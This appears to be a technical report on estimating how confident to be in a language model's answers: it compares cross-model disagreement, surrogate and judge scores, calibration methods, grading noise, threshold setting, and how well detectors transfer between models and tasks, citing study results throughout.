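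Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed adding a term for this kind of error. They sample answers from the target and from several other models and measure how similar in meaning each pair of answers is, from 0 to 1. If *S*_self is the average similarity among the target's own answers and *S*_cross is the average similarity between the target's answers and the other models' answers, then:

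inconsistency = 1 − *S*_self

disagreement = *S*_self − *S*_cross

total uncertainty = inconsistency + disagreement = 1 − *S*_cross

In the song example, *S*_self is 0.817 and *S*_cross is 0.078. The inconsistency is only 0.183, so if we looked only at self-consistency, we would think Elkie Brooks is probably right. The disagreement is 0.739, which brings the total to 0.922.

*S*_self cancels out in the last formula, so adding disagreement to inconsistency measures only how well the target agrees with other models. In the experiments, however, the group of models appears to include the target. With five models, the total then gives a weight of 0.2 to the target's agreement with itself and 0.8 to its agreement with the other models.

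### The experiment on ten tasks

The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The ten tasks were seven sets of questions, the GSM8K mathematics problems, translation from German and news summarization. They used 100 prompts per task, and Llama 3 70B graded the answers. Both methods used ten samples. Self-consistency drew all ten from the target, while total uncertainty drew two from each of the five models. The table shows the average AUROC over the five targets.

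| Task | Inconsistency alone | Disagreement alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Summarization | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| NQ-open (real search questions) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
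| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The total beat self-consistency on every task, by 0.07 on average. On seven of the ten tasks, disagreement alone had an AUROC of 0.60 or less, so it would be a poor replacement for self-consistency. It helps mainly where self-consistency is misleading. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest inconsistency, disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference was smaller among answers on which the target was inconsistent.

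Sampling several models worked better than sampling the target more often. On TriviaQA, the inconsistency of the target's answers had an average AUROC of 0.75 with ten samples and 0.77 with 20, while one sample from each of the five models reached 0.89. This comparison comes from a separate table that shows a much larger gain on TriviaQA than the paper's main results do, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

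The paper's only test on closed models used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The total raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This result is weaker than the one on the small open models' trivia answers, but in the same direction. The total also did better than self-consistency on TriviaQA when the target was Qwen2.5 32B and all the other models were much smaller. That setup is closer to that of a user with a strong closed target and small surrogates.

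### When disagreement is informative

Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement had a higher AUROC on tasks where the models answered the same questions correctly (correlation 0.72) and a lower AUROC on tasks where each model succeeded on different questions (correlation −0.72). They had expected disagreement to work best where the models' knowledge differed most. Both correlations are rough estimates because they come from only about ten tasks.

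Surrogate models can disagree with the target even when its answer is right. If only the target gets a fact right, the surrogates' wrong answers make the right one look uncertain. Disagreement also looks like uncertainty when a task has many good answers. Two accurate summaries, for example, can cover different points. Disagreement is the clearest signal when a question has one right answer that every model words similarly and many possible wrong ones.

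Using the total lowered the AUROC for about eight of the 50 combinations of model and task, and five of these involved Llama 3.1 8B. On GSM8K, where Llama was the most accurate of the five models, its AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.626. A strong closed target would often be more accurate than its surrogates too.

Comparing the target with models from other developers helped more than comparing it with slightly different copies of itself, which the researchers made by adding random noise to its weights. Hamidieh said in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that using models from different companies worked better than the more complex approaches the team had tried.

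### Calling the second model only in an uncertain band

Sampling a second model for every question can be expensive. Xue and colleagues therefore call it only when the target's self-consistency is neither high nor low. Their method has two stages:

1. Sample ten answers from the target and compute the inconsistency. If it is below a lower threshold, accept the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, flag the answer as wrong.
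2. If it lies between the two, sample ten answers from the second model and compare them with the target's. Flag the answer if the two sets differ by more than a third threshold.

To check whether a second model was necessary, the researchers first trained a small neural network on the pairwise comparisons among the target's answers to estimate the best result any self-consistency method could achieve. The best existing methods were already close to this limit. Adding comparisons with a second model raised the limit, even when the second model was weaker than the target. A weighted average of the two inconsistency scores, the same mixture rule as before, came close to the new limit.

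They then tested the two-stage method on 20 pairs of open models and three sets of short factual questions. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest average gain in AUROC over self-consistency was 0.10 on two of the sets and 0.07 on the third. The table shows how many questions had to go to the second model to get part of this gain.

| Question set | 70% of the gain | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
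| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 48.5% | 62.5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 43.0% | 53.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions (search questions) | 39.5% | 52.0% | 65.0% | 72.0% |

Users could skip between 13.5% and 28% of the calls to the second model and still keep 95% of the gain. If they accepted losing 30% of the gain, they could skip more than half of the calls.

How much compute the two-stage method saves depends on the models' sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter target and a 70-billion-parameter second model, checking every question adds ten times the compute of self-consistency, and the two-stage method can avoid a useful part of that. With a surrogate a tenth of the target's size, checking every question adds only about 10%, and skipping a quarter of the checks saves less than 3% of the total. Most of the compute then goes to sampling the ten answers from the target, which the two-stage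 method always does. For most surrogate setups, scoring every answer is simpler and takes nearly the same compute.

Skipping the consistent answers is also risky. If the target repeats a wrong answer in all ten samples, the inconsistency is near zero and the first stage accepts the answer, even though a second model is best at finding such errors. The song example would pass unchecked with any lower threshold above 0.183. Hamidieh and colleagues criticize the method for this reason. However, Xue and colleagues chose their thresholds on 400 labeled questions, so the band could widen where that helped, and it had to cover most questions to get nearly all of the gain. The two papers therefore disagree less than the criticism suggests. Users who narrow the band to save money are the most exposed to repeated errors.

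### When both signals carry the same error

Mixing the two signals can't correct an error they share. If the first answer in the four-answer example is a popular misconception, the surrogate's 0.95 reflects the same misconception. The mixed score is then highest for a wrong answer at both weights, and tie-breaking has moved that answer above two others that might be right.

In some fields, models often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In a field like this, agreement from a second model is weak evidence that the target is right. Pooling has worked better elsewhere. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate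 Hallucinations* (2025) pooled sampled answers from several models and measured their spread. For many combinations of models, this beat the same measure on one model's samples.

Averaging two scores helps less the more they overlap. Suppose each score has an AUROC of 0.65 and is normally distributed among right answers and among wrong ones. If the scores are uncorrelated within each group, their average has an AUROC of 0.71. The AUROC falls to 0.67 with a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.65 with a correlation of 1. In 2023, a mixture of GPT-4's stated confidence and Llama 2's probabilities reached 0.70, which suggests that the two overlapped little.

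The same calculation shows that mixing in a much weaker signal can lower the AUROC. Suppose the target's stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.88, the figure Dai and Wang report for GPT-5.2, and the surrogate has 0.66. Averaging the two equally on the same scale gives 0.87 if they are uncorrelated and 0.84 if their correlation is 0.3. Even the best weight would give only 0.89 in the first case and no gain in the second. For a target that states its confidence this well, using the surrogate to break ties is safer than giving it a weight of 0.4.

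In two of the experiments, limited use of a weaker model improved results, but relying on it more made them worse. On TruthfulQA, where Llama 2's confidence was almost useless for GPT-4, GPT-4's stated confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.665. The mixture lowered this to below 0.65, while tie-breaking raised it slightly. When Xue and colleagues used Llama 2 13B to check the much stronger Llama 3 70B, results first improved and then got worse as they called the 13B model more often.

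### When the weight comes from another task

Users without labeled answers for their own questions may do worse by copying a published weight than by weighting the signals equally. Hamidieh and colleagues tested different weights on inconsistency and disagreement. The best setting for CoQA, 30% inconsistency and 70% disagreement, raised the AUROC there from 0.800 with equal weights to 0.825. On NQ-open, the same setting gave 0.646, compared with 0.727 for equal weights and 0.676 for inconsistency alone. Of the eight tasks besides CoQA with usable figures, it did worse than inconsistency alone on five. (The translation figures in this test conflict with the paper's main results.) Equal weights were within 0.025 of the best setting on all nine tasks, so tuning offered little gain and risked a larger loss.

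Copying a weight between models is also a problem because the weight's effect depends on how widely each score varies. If the target's stated values range from 0.8 to 1 and the surrogate's probabilities from 0.2 to 1, a weight of 0.4 on the surrogate gives it most of the influence on the ranking. A new surrogate with a narrower range would have less influence at the same weight. The user can avoid this by converting both scores to ranks before mixing them.

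Fitting a combination of scores is much safer when the labeled answers come from the same kind of question. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) fitted combinations of several uncertainty scores to labeled answers. The combinations beat the best single score on AUROC in 30 of 32 settings, and as few as 100 labeled answers were enough for a gain. Combinations that used only the model's text, without token probabilities, also worked. Combinations fitted on one dataset still worked on another in 23 of 28 cases, and the failures came mainly from scores that behaved differently on the new data. These transfers stayed within one field, such as from one set of mathematics problems to another. The study did not test weights fitted on mathematics and used on factual questions, or fitted on GPT-4o's answers and used on Gemini's.

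## Calibrating the score and testing it before use

A score of 0.8, whether from one surrogate or a mixture, doesn't mean the target's answer has an 80% chance of being right. A surrogate's confidence in its own answer estimates the surrogate's accuracy, and Llama 2 70B was 14.7 points less accurate than GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment. Even if Llama's probabilities had matched its own accuracy perfectly, the ECE for GPT-4 would have been at least 0.147.

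A fine-tuned judge's scores reflect the accuracy of the models whose answers it was trained on. Pinocchio was trained on answers from seven mostly strong models. When Hayes and colleagues used it on four open models absent from its training data, its pooled ECE was 0.259. Its scores were probably too high, because Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as capable as three of the four, got only 21% of their 700 hard text questions right.

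### Fitting a curve from scores to accuracy

Recalibration corrects this with a curve that the user fits on labeled answers from the target. There are three common types.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *b*)))

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.8, a raw score *s* of 0.60 becomes 0.90 and a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.72, which might suit a target much stronger than its surrogate. Fitting two numbers takes little data, so about 100 labeled answers can be enough if they include a fair number of errors. Temperature scaling, a simpler version without *b*, always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a general shift like this one.

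Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It sorts the answers by score and merges neighbors wherever a higher score had lower accuracy. It can fit any rising shape, but it needs more data because each step is estimated from only some of the answers. In the five-answer example from the start of this report, the answers scored 0.5 to 0.9 were wrong, right, wrong, right and right. Isotonic regression gives them 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. After this, the ECE on those five answers is zero, but only because the curve overfits them. The curve also assigns a confidence of 1 to every score of 0.8 or more. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) warns that isotonic regression has no safeguard against very small samples.

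Spline fitting joins a few smooth curves at points called knots. It is more flexible than Platt scaling, and the fitted curve has no steps. *Generalized Correctness Models* used splines with two or four knots, fitted on 5% of a dataset (about 700 answers).

Platt scaling with a positive *a* keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression creates ties, which can raise or lower AUROC. In the five-answer example, AUROC rises from 0.83 to 0.92 because a wrong answer that had scored higher than a right one is now tied with it. If a score already ranks answers well, ties usually lower AUROC slightly. On three of Pinocchio's source models, isotonic regression lowered the mean AUROC from 0.874 to 0.866.

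### What a few hundred labels achieve

Hayes and colleagues fitted both kinds of curve on 100 labeled answers from each of the four unseen models and measured ECE on the rest, repeating this over 25 random splits.

| Target | AUROC | ECE before | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
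| Granite 4.1 30B | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |
| Pooled | 0.810 | 0.259 | 0.076 | 0.058 |

Some of the remaining error is probably measurement noise. Even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance if 1,500 test answers were spread evenly over 15 bins. With 300 answers, the ECE would be about 0.07 with 15 bins and about 0.04 with five, so a user with a small test set should use about five bins.

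Isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling on these models, except when the researchers excluded a whole subject area from training and recalibrated on about 100 answers from it. In that test, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.080.

A calibration curve can also adapt a judge to a new dataset. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, a judge trained on MMLU had an ECE of 0.105 on TriviaQA. Fitting a spline on 5% of the TriviaQA labels cut the ECE to 0.031, close to the 0.023 of a judge trained on TriviaQA. AUROC stayed at 0.896. The share of answers that the judge classified correctly rose from 82.8% to 84.4%, because the new curve moved the score above which an answer is classified as more likely right than wrong.

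Recalibrating a score that is already well calibrated can make it worse. When the same researchers recalibrated judges on the dataset used to train them, Platt scaling raised the ECE by 0.013 on average and isotonic regression by 0.005, while spline fitting and temperature scaling lowered it slightly. Platt scaling may have done poorly because the researchers applied it to the raw probability instead of the logarithmic form in the formula above. With that input, no choice of *a* and *b* leaves the scores unchanged.

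In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) used isotonic regression to recalibrate open models' own probabilities on school mathematics problems. Fifty labels were often enough, but the number needed depended on how hard the dataset was, perhaps because easy datasets produce few errors.

A low ECE after recalibration doesn't show that a score is useful. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt scaling often cut a measure of calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03, largely by compressing the scores into a narrow range near the average accuracy.

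### Collecting and grading the test answers

Benchmark results are a poor guide to how a score will work on a hospital's or a law firm's questions, so users need a test of their own. It takes six steps:

1. Sample real queries and collect the target's answers, with the same prompt and settings as in normal use.
2. Grade the answers, and check the grader.
3. Split the answers into parts for fitting the curve, choosing the threshold and testing. Keep every copy of a question in the same part.
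4. Compare the surrogate's score with cheap baselines.
5. Report an interval with every result.
6. Set the threshold, then confirm it on the test part.

With 500 labeled answers, for example, a user could fit the curve on 100, choose the threshold on 200 and test on the other 200. If copies of a question fall into different parts of this split, a trained probe or judge can get credit for an answer it has already learned. Copies include rewordings, which are common in real queries.

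The grader matters because its mistakes distort the measured AUROC. If a share *p* of the labels is wrong at random, *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) gives the result as:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*

This applies when about half of the answers are right. The loss is larger for a more accurate target, because even a few mislabeled right answers can make up much of the small group marked wrong. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for a target that is right 90% of the time.

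| Wrong labels | True AUROC 0.86, half right | True AUROC 0.65, half right | True AUROC 0.86, 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.860 |
| 5% | 0.824 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| 10% | 0.788 | 0.620 | 0.676 |
| 15% | 0.752 | 0.605 | 0.632 |

Grading noise therefore obscures a score's quality most when the score is good, a point also made in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026). An error rate of 15% is realistic, since Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *MCQA-Eval* that automatic graders are sometimes only 85% accurate on popular datasets. They also show that language models can disagree about whether an answer is right, and that one model can change its judgment between calls.

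Systematic grading errors can reverse the ranking of two methods, whereas purely random errors only shrink the gap between them, except by chance in a small test. Many researchers count an answer as right if its similarity to a reference answer exceeds a cutoff. *MCQA-Eval* varied this cutoff on CoQA, and one confidence method moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom. A user can check for systematic errors by having a person grade 100 randomly chosen answers without seeing the automatic grades. If the person's grades often differ from the automatic ones, the user should fix the grading before comparing any methods.

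### Baselines and intervals

Answer length and the target's stated confidence are baselines that take almost no extra work to test. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple measures based on answer length matched or beat elaborate detectors such as semantic entropy. It also showed that grading by word overlap with a reference answer is sensitive to length and exaggerates how well detectors work. If length beats the surrogate, the user should therefore recheck both the grader and the surrogate.

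The third baseline is a score based only on the question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each, and scored every answer by the probability of answering its question correctly. These scores had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A surrogate that reaches an AUROC of 0.83 on a user's mixed questions may therefore be measuring only their difficulty. To test for this, the user can compare the surrogate with a simple word-count classifier trained on the questions, or sample several answers to some questions and check whether the right ones score higher.

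A stronger baseline is a classifier trained on the text itself, without any surrogate of the kinds described so far. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) converted the source passage, question and answer into vectors with a small text-embedding model and trained ordinary classifiers on them. The best had an AUROC of 0.80, the same as the answering model's own token probabilities, while a probe on that model's hidden states reached about 0.88. These results come from one model with two billion parameters, and about 98% of the answers were to questions about a given passage, so the methods may rank differently elsewhere.

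Confidence intervals show whether a score's lead over a baseline is more than chance. With 200 test answers, 140 of them right, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.86. The interval usually comes from the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the test answers, allowing repeats, and recomputes the AUROC. Hayes and colleagues repeated this 2,000 times. To compare two scores, the user should compute the difference between them in each sample, because both scores are tested on the same easy and hard answers. If the test has several answers per question, the program should draw whole questions with all their answers.

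### Setting the threshold

Suppose the user wants at least 95% of the accepted answers to be right. On the 200 answers reserved for this step, a threshold of 0.9 keeps 60, and 57 of them are right. That is exactly 95%, but the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 98%, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%.

The estimate is also probably optimistic, because the user tried several thresholds and kept one that looked good. Alves and Vermeersch chose their thresholds on a validation sample in the same way, and they state that this doesn't guarantee the error rate on new answers. The user can check the threshold fairly on the remaining 200 answers, but the result will be noisy if the threshold again keeps about 60.

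More labels narrow the interval slowly. If 133 of 140 accepted answers are correct, the accuracy is still 95% and the lower end of the interval rises to 90%. Getting 140 accepted answers takes about 470 labeled test answers if the threshold keeps 30% of them. To show with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 95%, a user needs 59 accepted answers with no errors.

The telehealth simulation by Hayes and colleagues shows that even a fairly large test can leave the error rate uncertain. At a threshold of 0.9, Pinocchio accepted 272 of 1,006 answers (27%), and about 11 of the accepted answers (4.1%) were wrong. This gives an interval of roughly 2% to 7% for the error rate, so a hospital that allowed at most 5% errors could not be confident that this threshold met its limit.

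Some methods build in this caution by accepting a threshold only if the upper confidence bound on its error rate is below the limit. These methods are sensitive to grading errors. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that randomly flipping 1% of the correctness labels lowered coverage, the share of answers accepted, by only 1.9 points, but flipping 10% lowered it from 84.9% to 8.5%. The method stayed safe because it counted the grader's mistakes as the model's.

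### When the provider changes the model

If a provider replaces the model behind an API, the old curve and threshold may be wrong. Pinocchio's ECE before recalibration ranged from 0.213 to 0.296 on the four unseen models, so each needed its own correction. Ma and colleagues found that a curve fitted on one model or dataset often transferred unevenly to another.

If the new model is more accurate, the old scores will probably be too low and people will check more answers than necessary. If it is less accurate, they will probably be too high, and users will accept too many errors. The user should therefore send the original test questions to the new model, grade its answers and check four things in order:

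- whether the API still returns everything the method uses, such as token probabilities or a stated confidence
- whether the answers have changed in length or format, which matters especially for perplexity and for a judge that reads only the first 800 characters
- whether the AUROC is within the old interval
- whether the accuracy above the threshold still meets the limit

If only the accuracy has shifted, refitting the curve on about 100 new labels and setting a new threshold may be enough. If the ranking has also become worse, a judge may need more fine-tuning.

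Users can watch for unannounced model changes without any labels by tracking the share of answers that score above the threshold. If that share is normally 30% of 1,000 answers a week, it typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points by chance, so a fall to 25% is worth investigating. The questions may have changed instead of the model, but that is also a reason to run the test again.

### What each method costs

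The surrogate needs little compute. Pinocchio takes about 0.1 seconds per answer on one GPU, or just under three hours for 100,000 answers. Hayes and colleagues also released a text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters, a tenth of the size, and its AUROC was about the same (0.861 against 0.859). The table's times for the other methods assume that an 8B surrogate takes 0.1 seconds per answer with any method and that time grows in proportion to model size. The table also assumes 500 labeled answers for calibration and testing.

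| Method | Labeled answers before first use | GPU-hours for 100,000 answers | Work after the target changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's confidence in its own answer, 70B | 500 | About 24, and more for free text | New curve and threshold |
| Token probabilities of the target's answer, 8B | 500 | About 3 | New curve and threshold |
| Probe on hidden states, 8B | 500 and a few hundred for training | About 3 | New training labels, curve and threshold |
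| Fine-tuned judge, 8B | 500, and thousands more unless the user downloads a trained judge | About 3 | New curve and threshold, and sometimes more training |

Grading answers usually takes more work than the other steps. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, 500 answers take about 42 hours. Methods that need no training labels therefore save less work than they appear to, because the user still has to grade answers to test them.

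Paying people to check answers in daily use can cost even more. In the telehealth simulation, Hayes and colleagues assumed that a physician's review costs $25, a nurse's $10 and an automatic reply $0.50. Sending all 1,006 questions to physicians would cost $25,150, while routing them by Pinocchio's score would cost $11,654. But 26 of the automatic replies were wrong. If the reviewers would have caught every error, routing saves about $519 per wrong reply, so it is only worthwhile if an uncaught error costs less than that on average.

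## Where transfer between models fails

A confidence score may no longer rank right answers above wrong ones when a user applies a published result to a model or task that the researchers did not test. Refitting the calibration curve can't fix this ranking.

Users may borrow a score from a surrogate, such as the probability it assigns to the target's answer. They may also download a detector, which is a probe or judge that someone else trained on labeled answers. Or they may choose a method for a closed model because it beat another method on open models. These rankings matter here because researchers usually test surrogate methods on open models that they treat as closed.

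### Rankings of methods

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* measured how well such rankings transfer on a task where the model receives a screenshot and an instruction and replies with the point to click. An answer is right if the point is inside the correct element. The researchers applied 27 uncertainty methods to four open models on four sets of screenshots, then applied the eight that work through an API to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same sets. None of the eight uses a surrogate, so the study tests only whether a choice of method carries over from open to closed models.

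For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers ranked the methods by AUROC. They compared two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. For eight methods without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 84

If the best method drops to last place and the other seven each move up one, the squared rank differences sum to 49 + 7 = 56 and ρ is 0.33. The correlation can therefore be positive even when a user's first choice is the worst method.

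| Rankings compared | Methods | Pairs | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same open model, different datasets | 27 | 24 | 0.79 |
| Different open models, same dataset | 27 | 24 | 0.69 |
| Different open models, same dataset | 8 | 24 | 0.62 |
| Closed models, all combinations | 8 | 66 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B and a closed model, same dataset | 8 | 12 | 0.08 |

Cutting the list from 27 methods to eight barely lowered the agreement between open models (third row), so the shorter list can't explain the drop to 0.08 in the last row.

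The 95% interval for the 0.08 runs from −0.22 to 0.37, which is consistent with no transfer, but the comparison is too small to show that transfer is zero. With eight methods, a single correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. Four of the 12 did, two positive (both for Claude) and two negative (one each for Gemini and GPT-5.4). The eight methods are also not independent, since self-consistency, semantic entropy and the hybrid method all use the same five sampled clicks and tend to rise and fall together. The 12 pairs also share one open model, whose four rankings each appear three times. The true interval is therefore probably wider than the reported one.

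The differences between developers are even less certain. The paper describes the correlations for Claude as consistently positive, but two of the four in its table are slightly below zero. The data do support the weaker claim that rankings transferred less well from Qwen to these closed models than between open models, because even the upper end of the interval (0.37) is well below 0.62.

Using the method that did best for Qwen2.5-VL 72B on each dataset gives an AUROC about 0.10 below that of the closed model's best method, averaged over the 12 combinations. Choosing one of the eight methods at random would also lose about 0.10, so Qwen's results did not help in choosing. In the worst case, semantic entropy was the best method for Qwen but had an AUROC of 0.557 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.966 for stated confidence.

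Stated confidence explains part of the change. Its average AUROC was 0.54 for two open models specialized in clicking, 0.60 for two general open models and 0.68 for the closed models. The closed models differed widely, with averages of about 0.82 for Gemini, 0.67 for GPT-5.4 and 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a user can't assume that stated confidence works well on all closed models.

Once the target model's answers are labeled, comparing a handful of methods on them takes little work, and the benchmark results don't justify skipping this step. The benchmark tested clicks rather than text answers, so rankings of methods might transfer better for question answering.

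### Trained detectors

A detector can fail because the target changes, the questions change, or both. Srey and colleagues tested the effect of changing the questions. They sorted their seven question sets into three formats: short factual answer, yes/no and multiple choice. They trained probes on one set and tested them on another, in the same format or a different one. The table shows average AUROCs for Qwen3-8B.

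| Input to the probe | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Hidden states, averaged over layers and tokens | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Attention to the most recent tokens | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.588 |

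The attention and hidden-state probes did well on new questions in a familiar format but lost most of their lead when the format changed. Srey and colleagues suggest that attention and hidden states contain task-specific details, which a probe can learn instead of general signs of error. Internal variance, which combines entropy with two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers, lost almost nothing.

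That result does not justify using internal variance everywhere, because the ranking of the inputs changed substantially with Gemma 3 12B. Each of the two measures of variation between layers is also a single number, so a probe trained on it learns little more than whether high or low values mean "right". Srey and colleagues found that such probes sometimes learned this the wrong way round, so that probes trained on different datasets ranked the same answers in roughly opposite orders.

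Adding labels from one subject does not make a probe work well on others. In another test, Qwen3-8B wrote short texts about people, books, cities and other topics, and a language model split the texts into single claims and graded them. A probe trained on 64 claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.648 on that kind of biography and an average of 0.581 on eight other groups of texts. With 256 claims, the AUROC rose to 0.782 on that kind of biography but only to 0.620 on the other groups. Qwen3-8B's own entropy, which needs no training, had a higher average AUROC of 0.682 on the other groups.

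Grading may explain part of the gap, because the grader had reference texts only for the first group of biographies. But entropy scored about the same on both groups (0.669 on the first), so poor grading probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Zhu and colleagues' question-only probes, which predict a stronger model's errors, also transferred poorly between datasets.

A detector seems easier to transfer between models if its inputs mean the same thing for every model. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that receives the ten most probable tokens at each step as well as their probabilities. Earlier detectors of this kind received only the probabilities. Suppose a target is asked whether two medications interact and splits its probability 60/40 between two words. If the words are "No" and "None", the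 answer is the same either way, but if they are "No" and "Yes", the target may well be wrong. A detector that receives only the probabilities cannot distinguish the two cases.

The detector represents each token by a fixed list of random numbers that is the same for every target model. The researchers trained it on answers from Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3 8B to three question sets, then tested each trained detector on every other combination of model and question set. The table shows the average AUROCs. The untrained score is a simple statistic of the target's own token probabilities, such as their mean or minimum.

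| Change between training and test | Combinations | Untrained score | Detector, probabilities only | Detector, probabilities and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Model | 18 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Dataset, between HotpotQA and TriviaQA | 6 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Model and dataset, between HotpotQA and TriviaQA | 12 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Dataset, to or from Natural Questions | 12 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
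| Model and dataset, to or from Natural Questions | 24 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

When only the model changed, the new detector beat the probability-only detector and the untrained score in 17 of 18 cases each. When the dataset changed too, it did no better on average than the untrained score, even between two datasets that both contain factual questions without a supporting passage. Every detector performed near chance when transferred to or from Natural Questions, which came with a passage.

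The averages also don't show that transfer between two models can work in one direction but not the other. On HotpotQA, a detector trained on Llama's answers had an AUROC of 0.689 on Ministral's, but the reverse transfer gave 0.497. The researchers checked for one technical error but could not explain the difference.

This detector can't replace a surrogate because it needs the target's token probabilities. Goldshtein and colleagues also applied it to GPT-4.1, where its average AUROC was 0.718, compared with 0.674 for the probability-only version, but they don't report transfer to or from that model. Their labels are also rough, because an answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer anywhere, and the open models kept writing to 100 tokens even after they had finished answering.

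An older method needs only the target's text output. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) queried the target several times, altering the prompt slightly each time, for example by paraphrasing the supporting passage, reordering or repeating its sentences, or removing common words such as "the". They counted the different meanings among the answers, measured how many words the answers shared, and fitted a logistic regression on labeled answers to turn these features into a confidence score. The targets included GPT-4 and three open models.

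Pedapati and colleagues report that the same features were important for every target model on a given dataset, and that a regression fitted on one model's answers worked on the others without new labels. This is plausible because disagreement among a model's answers means much the same thing for any model. But they claim transfer only within a dataset, and their labels came from word overlap with a reference answer.

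A user with few labels should therefore use them on the right kind of question, even if some of the answers have to come from other models. Including several source models also helps, since Hayes and colleagues' judges trained on pooled data did better on unfamiliar models than judges trained on one source.

### Why a surrogate's score stops working

An untrained surrogate score uses no labels, so it can't be fitted to the wrong training data. It fails when the surrogate's probabilities have little to do with whether the particular target model is right, as with most of the proxies in *SelfCheckGPT*. This has several common causes, and the best remedy depends on the cause.

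The target may be much stronger than the surrogate. Suppose that the surrogate is confident exactly when it can answer a question itself, and that the target can answer all of those questions too. The surrogate is then never confident on a question that the target gets wrong, which is the best case for a weak surrogate. Its AUROC is:

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (surrogate's accuracy / target's accuracy)

For a target with 80% accuracy, a surrogate with 60% accuracy has an AUROC of 0.875. The AUROC falls to 0.69 when the surrogate's accuracy is 30% and to 0.56 when it is 10%, because the surrogate is equally unsure about nearly everything. Hayes and colleagues got nothing useful from Qwen3-VL-8B's self-consistency, but Pinocchio is the same model fine-tuned on labeled answers. Training may therefore help a weak surrogate more than any method of measuring its confidence without training.

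Problems that need long reasoning widen the gap, particularly when the provider hides the reasoning. The evidence is indirect, because Srey and colleagues probed the hidden states of the model that did the reasoning rather than a surrogate. They had Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B answer directly, after one sentence of reasoning, or after reasoning step by step. On two multiple-choice sets, the probes were generally weakest after one sentence. Step-by-step reasoning recovered some of the loss, but the probes often still did worse than on direct answers, even though the models' accuracy had not fallen.

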